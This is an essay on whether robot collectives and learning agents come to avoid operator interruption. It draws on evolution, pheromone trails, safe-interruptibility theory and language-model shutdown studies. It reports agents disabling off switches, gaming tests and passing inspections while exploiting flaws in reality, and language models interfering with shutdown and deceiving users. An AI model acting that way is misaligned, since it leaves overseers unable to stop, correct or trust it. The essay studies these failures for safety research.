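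A cell's kill switch is part of the DNA it copies, whereas an engineer can keep a robot's stop routine outside the genome. *Embodied Artificial Evolution*, which calls for kill switches in evolving machines, notes that changing how mutation works can be easy in robots and nearly impossible in cells. An engineer could therefore reduce the mutation rate for parts of a robot's genome. Neither measure would stop robots from evolving to look healthy when faulty, as the weeds evolved to look like rice.

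A rebound like the one in the mice could happen in robots. If an operator cleared the genomes of robots running mEDEA but missed one robot, that robot could spread its genome to all the others. The operator could prevent this by immediately loading a known genome into each cleared robot and blocking it from accepting others, much as the competing strain took up the space in the gut.

The fox experiment applies most directly when people choose which robots reproduce. A laboratory that selects parents on a central computer could favour robots that let people pick them up. Under mEDEA, an operator who only removes some robots has less control than the fox breeders had, and would also need to change the copying rules.

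Even a breeder may end up selecting for a good score instead of the intended behaviour. Lehman and colleagues describe a system that evolved repairs for faulty software and scored them with automatic tests. One sorting program passed by always returning an empty list, because the test did not count an empty list as out of order. Another program deleted the files that held the correct answers, which gave it and all its competitors perfect scores. The fox breeders tested each pup repeatedly, in a cage and loose among other pups. An operator who wanted approachable robots would need to test them during normal work, or the robots might evolve to approach people only during tests.

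## Can traces left in the environment steer a collective away from the operator?

In the culled populations, genes or program code changed. A collective can also shift away from its operator without any change to its controllers if the robots respond to traces that other robots have left on the ground. An operator who removes a robot also prevents it from leaving more traces, which changes what later robots do.

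### Building and gathering through traces

Biologists call this kind of coordination stigmergy. Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 in a study of how termites build. *From Local Actions to Global Tasks*, by Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg, describes the process. Termites make small mud balls containing a little pheromone, a chemical that other termites respond to, and at first drop them at random. A termite is more likely to drop its ball where it senses other balls and more pheromone, so some heaps grow into columns. Pheromone drifting from a neighbouring column makes termites build towards that column until the tops meet in an arch.

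Beckers and colleagues tested whether robots could gather objects in a similar way. They spread 81 pucks evenly over a square arena 2.5 metres wide and put in one to five robots, each with a C-shaped gripper for pushing pucks. Each robot drove straight ahead until it met an obstacle, then turned away through a random angle. If three or more pucks pressed against the gripper, the robot left them there, backed off and turned at random. The robots could not communicate or sense the difference between a cluster of three pucks and a cluster of thirty.

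All the pucks still ended up in one cluster. A robot could take pucks from a cluster only by grazing its edge, and if it hit the cluster more squarely while pushing pucks, it usually added them. Large clusters were easier to hit and slightly harder to graze, so they grew while small ones shrank. Groups of three robots finished fastest on average. In groups of four or five, the robots spent more time avoiding one another and sometimes broke up clusters as they turned.

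Every ten minutes, the experimenters stopped the robots by hand, recorded the clusters and restarted the robots. The pucks stayed where they were, so the work continued from the same point. A single robot breaking down also made little difference, because the others drove around it and soon collected its pucks. The experimenters had more influence when they changed the arena by putting down a saucer. Three robots built their cluster around it in 126 minutes.

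### Two routes and one operator

Pucks stay put, but many traces fade. Ants that lay pheromone trails have to keep renewing them. If *m* is the amount of marking on a route, *d* the amount added in one round of trips and *ρ* the fraction that evaporates in a round, then

new *m* = *m* + *d* − *ρm*.

Suppose 100 robots collect objects from two equally good places, at the ends of routes A and B. Each robot leaves one unit of marking on its route, only on its way back. The marks last one round, so *ρ* = 1. Each robot chooses a route with probability proportional to the marks on it, and the routes start out equally marked. The operator works at the far end of route B, removes 20% of the robots there before they turn back, and restarts them at the base for the next round.

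In the first round, 50 robots take each route. All 50 return along A but only 40 along B, so in the next round 44% of the robots choose B. The ratio of B's traffic to A's is multiplied by 0.8 every round. After ten rounds it is 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107, and B's share is

0.107 / 1.107 ≈ 10%.

The operator now catches about two robots per round instead of ten. None of the robots has detected the operator or changed its controller. They cannot distinguish a route where someone has removed robots from one that fewer robots used.

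Route B's share of traffic would fall by the same amount if the operator kept the removed robots, even though none would switch to route A. Route A would carry 50 robots throughout, while traffic on B would fall from 50 to about five. To find out whether traces are steering robots away, an observer would therefore need to check whether traffic on the other route has grown.

The calculation resembles the earlier model of selection, with routes in place of genomes. Each robot in effect copies the route of a randomly chosen robot that came back, and fewer robots copy route B because fewer come back along it. As with genomes, chance matters in a small collective. With 20 robots and no operator, B's share after ten rounds would have a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points.

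The shift can also persist after the operator leaves. If that happens after ten rounds, B's expected share stays at 10%, because the robots renew the marks in the same proportions every round. If B ever loses all its traffic, it also loses all its marks, and no robot will choose it again unless some explore at random.

How fast traffic shifts depends on how strongly robots respond to marks. Beckers and colleagues explain that ants respond non-linearly, which favours trails that are already strong. B's share would fall to about 4% after three rounds if the robots chose in proportion to the square of the marks, but would settle at 44% if they chose in proportion to the square root. *Stigmergic optimal transport* (2026) presents a theory in which agents respond to relative rather than absolute levels of pheromone, so an operator who wiped half the marks off each route would not change their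 choices.

### When the effect weakens or disappears

Small changes to the example make a large difference:

| Change to the example | Share choosing B after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| No change | 10% |
| Robots mark equally on the way out and on the way back | 26% |
| A tenth of the marks evaporates each round | 45% |
| Robots mark only on the way out | 50% |
| A replacement finishes each removed robot's trip and marks the route | 50% |
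| The operator changes route every round | 50% |

Replacing the removed robots prevents the effect only if the replacements leave the marks that the removed robots would have left. New robots that start from the base choose a route like the others, and most of them soon choose A. Instead of replacing a robot, an operator could lay its marks by hand. Robots that mark on the way out have already left their marks by the time this operator reaches them, but an operator who caught them near the base could still prevent most of the marking.

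Long-lasting marks delay the shift. The figure of 45% assumes that earlier traffic has built up a stock of marks, which new trips change only slowly. B's share would take just over 100 rounds to reach 10%. If the marks never evaporated, reaching 10% would take tens of thousands of rounds, even if there were only one round's marks at the start.

Some robots leave lasting traces without any marking equipment. In *Emergence of Stigmergic Transport in Granular Environments* (2026), a robot pushed through loose grains and left nearly empty tracks with denser edges. When the grains were packed densely enough, the robot tended to follow its own tracks, although nothing in its design made it keep to a direction. The experimenters stopped it and turned it back towards the middle whenever it reached the arena's edge, because it might otherwise have followed the boundary. On a dusty or cluttered floor,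 tracks like these could keep robots on a route long after an operator had started removing robots from it.

The operator's simplest countermeasure is to move. After ten rounds at route B, an operator who moved to A would find 90 robots there and catch 18 in the first round. If the operator stayed at A, traffic would shift back to B, and the two routes would be even again after another ten rounds. An operator who always removed robots from the busier route would keep traffic roughly balanced. The traces that robots steer by show only where other robots have recently come back from, not where the operator is.

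### What happened when researchers removed ants

Researchers have repeatedly removed returning foragers from red harvester ant colonies to see how the other ants respond. These foragers search separately for scattered seeds rather than following pheromone trails to food, and an ant waiting inside the nest is more likely to leave when it touches antennae with ants bringing seeds back. The experiments therefore test what happens when foragers fail to return, but in a system that relies on contact between ants rather than marks left in the environment.

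Gordon, Holmes and Nacu (2008), in *The short-term regulation of foraging in harvester ants*, reduced the number of returning ants for three to five minutes. Foraging usually decreased within two to three minutes and then recovered within five. Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon (2012), in *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information*, prevented ants from returning for about three minutes in each of 62 trials. They reproduced the changes in outgoing traffic with a rule much like the trace equation:

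new departure rate = old rate + gain × ants returned − 0.05 × ants departed.

The gain measures how strongly each returning ant stimulates others to leave. If no ants return, the expected departure rate drops by about 5% at each time step, to a minimum of 0.01 ants per second. The ants waiting at the entrance take the place of marks on the ground, since each return increases the flow out of the nest and each departure leaves fewer ants ready to go.

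Removing returning ants for longer had longer-lasting effects. Pinter-Wollman, Bala and colleagues (2013), in *Harvester ants use interactions to regulate forager activation and availability*, put a glass ceiling over the area just inside the nest entrance and collected returning ants in plastic boxes for either three or ten minutes. In the ten-minute trials, the number of ants waiting near the entrance fell for almost five minutes, as some went deeper into the nest, and then levelled off. Outgoing traffic recovered more slowly than in the three-minute trials.

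Horned lizards sometimes sit near these ants' trails and eat passing foragers. Pinter-Wollman and colleagues suggest that the slower response helps a colony withstand such attacks. *A feedback control principle common to several biological and engineered systems* gives an example in which no ant returns for 20 minutes and departures stop, as might happen with a predator nearby. A colony can thus expose fewer ants to a predator that the ants inside have never met. The response may not have evolved because of predators, though. Poor food supply also reduces returns, and foraging less on bad days saves water, which could favour the response too.

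A robot collective with this rule would send out fewer robots when an operator removed some. That would reduce the operator's opportunities to intervene, but it would be easy to notice because the work would also slow down. In the two-route example, the same number of robots keep working, but somewhere else.

Harvester ants use marks to choose among up to eight foraging trails. Each morning, 30 to 50 ants called patrollers go out before the thousands of foragers. In *How patrollers set foraging direction in harvester ants*, Greene and Gordon (2007) kept patrollers off the part of the nest mound that led to one trail, and fewer foragers then used that trail. Adding an extract from the gland that produces the patrollers' marks restored the traffic, but an extract from another gland did not.

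This is the closest biological parallel to the two routes. Greene and Gordon changed where ants went by interfering with the few that laid the marks, and reversed the effect by supplying marks themselves. An operator who often picked up the few robots that scout ahead might likewise redirect a much larger group without touching it. They also found that without patrollers, most foragers took the direction they had used the day before. Clearing the marks may therefore not be enough to bring individuals back to a route if they also have their own memories.

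### Robots that lay marks

Engineers have found it difficult to give robots a pheromone. They have stored virtual marks in electronic tags around a room, projected them onto the floor, and had robots deposit alcohol or wax. *Phormica* (Salman, Garzón Ramos et al., 2020) introduced a system in which e-puck robots shine ultraviolet light onto a coated floor. The coating turns from white to magenta and fades back in about 50 seconds, much as a pheromone evaporates.

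Salman, Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024), in *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms*, used this floor to test whether a computer could design how robots use marks. Their method, Habanero, combines ready-made behaviours, such as moving towards or away from marks, with conditions for switching between behaviours. It tests combinations in simulation and loads the best one it finds onto the robots. The researchers compared Habanero with evolved neural networks, a random walk, and designs by ten people using the same building blocks. Habanero performed best overall in four three-minute missions with eight real robots.

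In one mission, robots scored two points per time step in a blue area and one in a green area. The lights marking the areas went out after 70 to 90 seconds. By then, Habanero's robots had gathered in the blue area, and most used their marks to stay in or near it, even though the rest of the mission lasted about twice as long as a mark takes to fade. Real robots can thus keep up a pattern after its cause has gone. If a collective had moved away from an operator, its marks might similarly keep it away after the operator left.

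Another mission required robots to keep moving until a blue stop signal appeared somewhere on the wall, and then stand still. With Habanero's programs, the robots that saw the signal stopped and marked the floor, and robots that saw the marks stopped too. Traces can therefore relay an operator's signal to robots that cannot see it.

With the evolved networks, the robots instead used marks to repel one another towards the walls, where they stopped at around the time the signal typically appeared. They did not respond properly to the signal itself and scored poorly when it came at other times, though someone watching a typical run might have thought they were obeying it. An operator who relied on a stop signal would need to send it at unexpected moments to detect this failure.

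Salman and colleagues did not test whether removing robots from one area made the others move elsewhere, and newer work on robot traces does not seem to have tested this either. The robots in Salman's study could sense only whether a mark was present, not how strong it was, so they could not have chosen between routes in proportion to the strength of the marks. The system would still suit such an experiment, because an operator could use an ultraviolet lamp to make the marks that the missing robots would have left.

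Some recent designs could produce avoidance more directly. *Adaptive Repulsive Pheromone Clustering for Foraging Robot Swarms* (2026) concerns marks that repel robots instead of attracting them. *X-SYCON* (2025) describes a method for coordinating robots in disaster areas without messages. The method keeps separate maps of demand and hazard, and designers can adjust how robots weigh one against the other. If a robot counted being picked up as a hazard and recorded it after its release, other robots would immediately start avoiding the place. A designer could prevent this by not counting interventions as hazards.

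An operator could also use marks to lead robots back. *Ant swarm functional control via stigmergic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2026) explores how learning agents might steer simulated ants through pheromone. But designers may want robots to resist false trails. *Hacking the Colony* (2022) simulates a colony in which half the members lay misleading pheromone that never evaporates, while the others lay cautionary pheromone to defend themselves. Such a defence could also keep robots from following an operator's trail to the repair bench, unless they could recognise the operator's marks.

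### When the response to traces can evolve

In the two-route example, past removals change the marks but not the robots' controllers. New robots with the same controllers would also mostly choose A if the marks were still there, and the original robots would split evenly again if someone marked both routes equally. By contrast, a robot that had evolved to flee from shadows would still flee from them on an unmarked floor. The shift toward A is therefore not evolved avoidance, although both reduce the number of robots the operator reaches.

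The two can combine if robots inherit different responses to marks. Suppose some robots follow the marks as before and others ignore them, choosing either route with equal probability. The operator still removes a fifth of the robots on route B each round, but now erases their genomes and restarts them with copies of other robots' genomes. A robot that ignores marks has a 10% chance of removal per round, so it has a 35% chance of lasting ten rounds.

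While followers are rare, nearly all the marks come from robots that ignore marks. These robots leave four marks on B for every five on A, so a follower chooses B 44% of the time and has a 39% chance of lasting ten rounds. Once almost all the robots are followers, traffic moves away from B, and a follower's chance of lasting the first ten rounds rises to 55%. Its chance of lasting the next ten is 91%, while a robot that ignores marks still has a 35% chance. Selection for following marks is therefore weak at first and becomes much stronger as followers spread.

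Following marks would meet the definition of avoidance if it spread because it made removal less likely. The robots would not need to sense the operator, because they could respond to the marks instead. But following could also spread because marks lead to food or to other robots. A comparison of populations with and without removals would have to measure how strongly robots from each population respond to the same marks, since even robots that had evolved to follow marks would split evenly on a floor with equal marks.

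It is harder to predict how selection would change the amount of marking a robot does. A robot's marks help every follower that uses them, including competitors, but only the robot that leaves them spends any time or energy on marking. Heavier marking could still spread if the robots that benefited tended to carry the same genome as the marker, as they might where robots pass genomes to others they meet on the same route. If an area became crowded, selection could instead favour robots that left fewer marks, just as the robots searching for food evolved to stay dark while feeding.

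Harvester ants give some idea of how much variation selection might have to act on. Gordon, Dektar and Pinter-Wollman (2013), in *Harvester Ant Colony Variation in Foraging Activity and Response to Humidity*, removed returning ants in 94 trials with 17 colonies. Each returning ant stimulated more departures when the air was humid, but the colonies did not differ significantly in how strong this response was. They did differ consistently in how much they foraged, though whether that affects how many offspring colonies they produce is unknown. In robots, mutation could supply far more variation, because an engineer can make the response to marks a single number in the genome.

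## Do robots that learn by reward come to avoid interruption?

A robot can also come to avoid its operator within its own lifetime, with no copying of genomes and no marks on the floor. In reinforcement learning, a robot receives a number called a reward after each action and gradually changes its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect more reward. If interruptions reduce the robot's reward, it may learn to make them rarer. Whether it does depends largely on how the learning algorithm handles the interrupted attempts.

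### A warehouse where it rains half the time

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. The outdoor reward is higher because that work is more important. But it rains half the time, and then the operator shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it gets no reward for the trip.

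Suppose the robot chooses once per shift. Many algorithms keep a table of estimates, with one entry for each action in each situation. After every trip, the robot updates its entry for going outside:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (target − old estimate)

Here *α* is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, and the target is the value of what comes next. Two classic algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, use different targets. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next, which is 1 on dry days, when it carries a box, and 0 on wet days, when it shuts down. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available, which is carrying a box on both dry and wet days.

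If both algorithms estimate the value of going outside at 0.8, the learning rate is 0.1, and the operator interrupts the next trip, Sarsa lowers its estimate to 0.72 and Q-learning raises its estimate to 0.82. Over many trips, Sarsa's estimate settles around 0.5 and Q-learning's approaches 1. Indoor work gives a reward of 0.6, so the Sarsa robot stays indoors and the Q-learning robot goes out.

Sarsa is an on-policy algorithm, so it learns the value of what the robot actually does, including any interruptions. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn the value of one policy while the robot follows another. In the warehouse, it learns the value of uninterrupted work even though the operator keeps interrupting the robot.

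The Sarsa robot's preference for indoor work counts as avoidance because it comes from earlier trips that ended in interventions. The preference develops once the operator interrupts more than 40% of trips. The Q-learning robot does not avoid the operator, but it earns an average reward of only 0.5 per shift when it could earn 0.6 indoors.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes a more serious form of avoidance than staying indoors. A robot exploring at random might lock a door or disable the operator, then discover that its trials last longer and earn more reward. It could learn to do this without knowing about a shutdown button, so hiding the button from its sensors would not prevent it. The paper proposes continuing the robot's experience in a virtual environment while the operator controls the real machine.

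### What the guarantee requires

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property under the following conditions:

- The task has a finite number of situations, and the robot can get from any of them to any other.
- Rewards stay within fixed limits, and learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. For each entry in the table, the rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.
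- The robot tries every action in every situation infinitely often despite the interruptions, while the share of its choices that are random falls towards zero.
- An interruption temporarily replaces the robot's action, depending only on the current situation, and leaves the rewards of the task alone.
- The probability that an interruption takes effect is below 1 at first and rises towards 1.

The last condition is awkward for an operator because it requires the button to fail sometimes. If every attempt to work outside ended in an interruption, the robot would never learn that carrying a box earns a reward of 1. Under one schedule that satisfies the theorem, a press of the button fails with probability 1/ln *t* at time step *t*. After a million steps, about one press in 14 would still fail. The theorem also allows any fixed fraction of this probability, which makes failures rarer, but the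 robot then takes longer to explore.

Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but Orseau and Armstrong found a simple fix. When the operator overrides the robot, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one. They also proved a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offer this as a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent would resist shutdown because it reduces the agent's expected reward.

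These theorems describe what happens after unlimited experience, and a real robot may behave differently long before then. The way its software records an interruption also matters. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested two algorithms in a small grid that simulated a warehouse. An agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 per step. A corridor on the way had a 50% chance of holding the agent in place for the rest of the run, which could last up to 100 steps. The agent could also take a detour over a button that disabled the interruption. The on-policy algorithm, A2C, learned to use the button, but the off-policy algorithm, Rainbow, did not.

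Rainbow's result depended on a small change to the software so that, during an interruption, it recorded the action the agent was forced to take instead of the one it had proposed. If the warehouse robot recorded every rainy trip as an unrewarded attempt to carry a box, it would value carrying at 0.5 and stay indoors even with Q-learning.

### Which learners disable the off switch

Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that whether an algorithm learns on-policy or off-policy does not reliably predict whether it avoids interruption. They trained four algorithms on a version of the off-switch task and on a task in which the agent passed a bottle of whisky. Drinking the whisky earned a small reward but made many of the agent's later moves random.

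| Algorithm | What it learns from | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | A next action drawn from its own policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The next action that really happens | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | The total reward of each policy | Yes | No |

Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but leaves the switch alone, because it uses the same fix as Orseau and Armstrong's version. Some of its runs later fluctuated between strategies, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a learning rate that did not decrease.

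The result for evolution strategies is the most relevant to evolved robots. These algorithms vary a whole policy and favour the variants that collect the most reward. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether it would be easy to make methods that search directly among policies safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt explain that such a method ignores how the reward came about, so it favours any policy that gains from escaping interruption. Selection on genomes likewise depends on how many copies a genome leaves, and it includes nothing like Q-learning's estimate of what would have happened without the operator.

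The whisky task shows a drawback of ignoring interruptions. An algorithm that ignores an operator's overrides can also ignore damage that changes its actions. A robot with such an algorithm might keep driving over rough ground that jams its wheels, because it values each route as if its wheels would always move as commanded.

Langlois and Everitt also tested whether the algorithms would learn to pass an inspection. An agent could do a task properly in reality for a reward of 2, or exploit a flaw in the reward for 3. A supervisor first simulated the agent's policy. If the policy exploited the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a penalty of 3. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both simulation and reality, and the supervisor kept catching it. In all 100 runs, evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved properly in simulation and exploited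 the flaw in reality, much as Avida's organisms stopped replicating during their test. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's behaviour arguably preferable, because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

### When one robot's interruptions change another robot

Using a safely interruptible algorithm in each robot does not make a whole collective safely interruptible. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Each car earns reward for arriving quickly and loses some for driving too close to the car in front. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. But he does not dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, although nobody has interrupted it. When Adam later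 needs to brake because of snow, he can't do so safely.

A small game, adapted from the one in their proof, shows how this happens. Two robots each choose door A or door B, and each gets a reward of 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. They have learned to meet at door A. The operator then starts sending the second robot to door B in 60% of rounds. The first robot's average reward is now 0.4 at door A and 0.6 at door B, so it learns to go to door B, treating its partner's interruptions as part of the environment.

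One remedy is for each robot to observe what the others do and keep a separate estimate for every combination of actions. Meeting at door A is still worth 1, however often the operator redirects the second robot. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that, with enough exploration, Q-learning then satisfies a condition they call dynamic safe interruptibility, which requires that interruptions not change what a robot learns from a step, given the same situation and actions. The drawback is the size of the table, since ten robots with four actions each have more than a million combinations in every situation.

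Robots that track only their own actions need a different remedy. After each step, they all receive a signal showing whether the operator interrupted any robot, and if so, they all discard that step. In the game, this leaves only rounds in which the second robot chose for itself, so door A again gives a reward of 1. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that this restores the condition, but it can waste a lot of experience. If an operator independently interrupted each of 20 robots in 5% of steps, the collective would discard about 64% of all steps.

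Discarding experience can also create bias. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example with two actions worth 1/2 and 1/3 on average, leaving aside the discount for delay. The action worth 1/3 sometimes leads to a state where the learner is always interrupted. If the learner deletes every episode that reaches this state, the remaining episodes make the action seem worth 2/3. The learner then prefers that action and is interrupted more often.

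The method of El Mhamdi and colleagues avoids this problem because interruptions depend on the situation before the robots act, not on how the step turns out. An operator who stepped in only after a robot had dropped a box would break this rule. Deleting those episodes would make careless handling seem more rewarding than it is.

Even with the right signal, interruptions can affect which of several stable arrangements a collective settles into, because they make robots practise some situations more than others. The proofs also cover tables of estimates, not neural networks. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that neural networks could adapt too closely to the situations that interruptions produce.

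### Training on the intervention itself

Some engineers use interventions as a training signal, deliberately teaching machines to need fewer of them. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, taught a small electric car to follow a lane using one camera. The car earned reward for forward speed until the safety driver took over, which ended the episode. The driver then returned the car to the middle of the lane for another attempt.

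On a 250-metre stretch of private road, a car steering at random averaged 7 metres per takeover, and one driving straight ahead averaged 23. The best version of the learner, which compressed the camera image before using it, drove the whole stretch without a takeover after 11 training episodes lasting 15 minutes in total.

The car used an off-policy algorithm but still learned to avoid takeovers. This does not contradict Orseau and Armstrong, because their theorem covers interruptions that temporarily replace a robot's action. A takeover of the car ended the episode, and the algorithm counted all later reward as zero, so the researchers had in effect made avoiding takeovers the task.

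Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, went further and removed the task reward. Their algorithm gives a reward of −1 for the step just before a person intervenes and 0 for every other step. After intervening, the person may steer the robot for a while, but the robot does not have to imitate the correction. Luo and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision, but the car would do better to learn to avoid such situations than to copy the braking.

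The method was tested on simulated control tasks and on a real robot arm, supervised by a person with a 3D mouse. In the simulations, it performed on average two to three times as well as the best competing methods that imitate corrections. The advantage was largest when the corrections were poor.

The method assumes that people are more likely to intervene when the robot chooses a bad action. If the operator can see one side of the workshop better than the other, the robot will receive more penalties on that side for the same mistakes, and may learn to work where the view is poor. This would raise its reward just as working better would. In principle, a robot could earn a perfect score by unplugging the 3D mouse, if it tried this during training.

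The timing of interventions can also mislead a robot, because people often react some time after a mistake. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) studied this in three simulated driving tasks. Its method performed worse when the researchers replaced an expert's labels with a rougher threshold for when intervention was due. A robot that receives its penalty late may learn to avoid whatever it was doing when the operator arrived, such as waiting in an accessible place.

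Luo and colleagues also mention a navigation system from 2020 that learned to predict where a user would halt it and then avoided those places. Machines that learn by reward can therefore come to avoid intervention, at least when their designers train them to. The remaining question is whether this improved the work, as the designers hoped.

### Better work or evasion?

The number of interventions combines two things that an operator would want to know separately:

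interventions = faults × share of faults that lead to an intervention

Suppose a robot makes 25 faults an hour and the operator intervenes in 80% of them, or 20 times an hour. If interventions later fall to five an hour, the robot may be making only about six faults an hour, with the operator still catching 80%, or it may still be making 25, with the operator catching only 20%. The operator could find out which by having someone count every fault in a random sample of recordings, including those nobody noticed at the time.

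In the driving experiment, the drop in takeovers almost certainly reflects better driving. The safety driver sat in the car and the route was fixed, so the car could not avoid supervision or choose an easier road. Kendall and colleagues warned that on open roads, a car might avoid difficult manoeuvres such as turning right in Britain. To detect this, an engineer would have to assign the routes and count unfinished journeys as failures.

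The driver could also undo an episode that ended for reasons unrelated to the car's driving, such as another vehicle needing the road. Undoing an episode restored the software to its earlier state, which kept the car from learning to avoid interruptions it had not caused. This relied on the driver to judge the reason for each interruption fairly.

Another useful test is to compare behaviour with and without the operator. In one task that Leike and colleagues designed, an agent could take a forbidden shortcut, and lost reward for doing so only if a supervisor was present, which the agent could observe. Both algorithms, including Rainbow, which had ignored the off switch, learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away. A robot that is indifferent to interruption may therefore still behave differently when nobody is watching.

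An experimenter can isolate the effect of interruptions by running the same situation with and without them. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) did this for simulated drones. Each pair of runs had the same starting conditions and random traffic, but only one included an override. The study used 500 pairs for each of four combinations of override timing and duration. It also transplanted the controller's memory between runs to separate the effect of a disrupted memory from that of being in a different place. For a learning robot, an experimenter could pair whole training histories in the same way and then compare how the two robots respond to the operator.

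Careless counting of where a learner spends its time can make it seem to avoid interruption. rmoehn, a contributor to an online forum, compared how long a cart spent in different areas when it was interrupted after crossing a boundary on the right and when it was not. The uninterrupted cart could cross the boundary, come back and add more time on the right, but the interrupted cart could not come back, so it seemed to prefer the left even if its policy had not changed. When rmoehn stopped counting at the first crossing in both cases, interruptions no longer obviously pushed the cart to the left.

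The number of interventions would be even harder to interpret in a fleet of robots. If one operator watches many robots, interventions on one may fall because another is keeping the operator busy. Reset-free learning, in which robots practise without a person returning them to a starting position, would also reduce interventions, even if the robots made as many errors as before.

### Selection among learners

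An engineer who trains many robots may also copy the most successful ones. In population-based training, several learners train side by side, and at regular intervals the program replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found that this extra step can lead learners to behave in ways they would not have learned alone.

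In one test, an agent chose between two actions, cooperating and defecting. Cooperating cost half a point immediately but earned a whole point at the next step:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives an agent half a point more at the current step, but an agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues used a learning algorithm that considered only the immediate reward, and agents trained individually almost always learned to defect. With population-based training, agents often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent copying. Agents that happened to cooperate received more reward, so the program copied them.

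Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as if it did not exist, and revealed if the learner can learn to act on it. Their experiments did not involve interruption, but the numbers they used could also describe a robot that hides from its operator. Suppose the robot loses half a point of work by hiding now, but prevents the operator from causing a one-point loss at the next step. A robot that learns only from immediate reward has no reason to hide. But hiding could spread if an engineer keeps copying the robots with the highest scores.

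Selection could undo the safe interruptibility of Q-learning in the same way. The engineer might run 20 Q-learning robots in the rainy warehouse and regularly replace the four lowest earners with copies of the four highest. Robots that go outside earn 0.5 per shift on average, while any that happen to stay indoors earn 0.6 and are more likely to be copied. The copies would tend to go back outside as they kept learning. But the engineer also copies their learning rates, so selection could favour robots that learn too slowly to stop staying indoors.

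The engineer could prevent this by ranking the robots only on shifts without rain. Outdoor work would then score 1. This would not create the bias that deleting episodes can cause, because the robots do not affect the weather.

Krueger and colleagues tested a more general remedy, called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment. If a learner sacrifices something now, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. In most cases this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of individual training, but with ten learners and copying after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training had improved predictions of what users would click but had also made their interests change faster. In a robot collective, context swapping would mean moving controllers between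 robots often enough that a controller rarely benefited from its own hiding.

Removing the selection step would not always be enough. Even without copying between learners, a Q-learning agent that considered only immediate reward cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent tended to repeat its actions, so it usually cooperated just after having cooperated, which made cooperation look better than it was.

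### Language models and the off switch

Most recent tests of shutdown resistance have been run on language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can follow written instructions, use software and control robots. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a test in which a model worked through a series of questions and found out partway that requesting the next one would trigger its shutdown. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions.

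*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, 2026) reports large differences between models. Some interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly told not to. The results also depended on how strong and clear the instruction was and where it appeared. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey it when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers usually put general instructions, than in the user's message.

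Researchers disagree about how much this shows about language models in general. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but notes that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the experimental finding from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist shutdown when resisting would lead to catastrophe.

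Researchers also disagree about the cause. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the written reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in one of these tests. The model seemed to be trying to finish what it treated as its main task, and it stopped resisting when told that allowing shutdown took priority. This is good evidence against a drive for self-preservation in that case. It does not explain why some models in Schlatter's tests interfered with shutdown despite an explicit instruction to allow it, although a strong tendency to finish tasks might.

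Self-preservation does not fully explain some other results either. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study in which language models defied orders and deceived users when asked to delete a different model. An operator might therefore have to test whether a system will allow another system to be shut down, as well as itself.

The test closest to an operator's situation with a collective used a physical robot. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model had the task of patrolling a room with a robot dog and could see through the dog's camera. The room contained a large red button labelled as the dog's shutdown. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. In simulated trials, an explicit instruction to allow shutdown made this less common but did not eliminate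 it.

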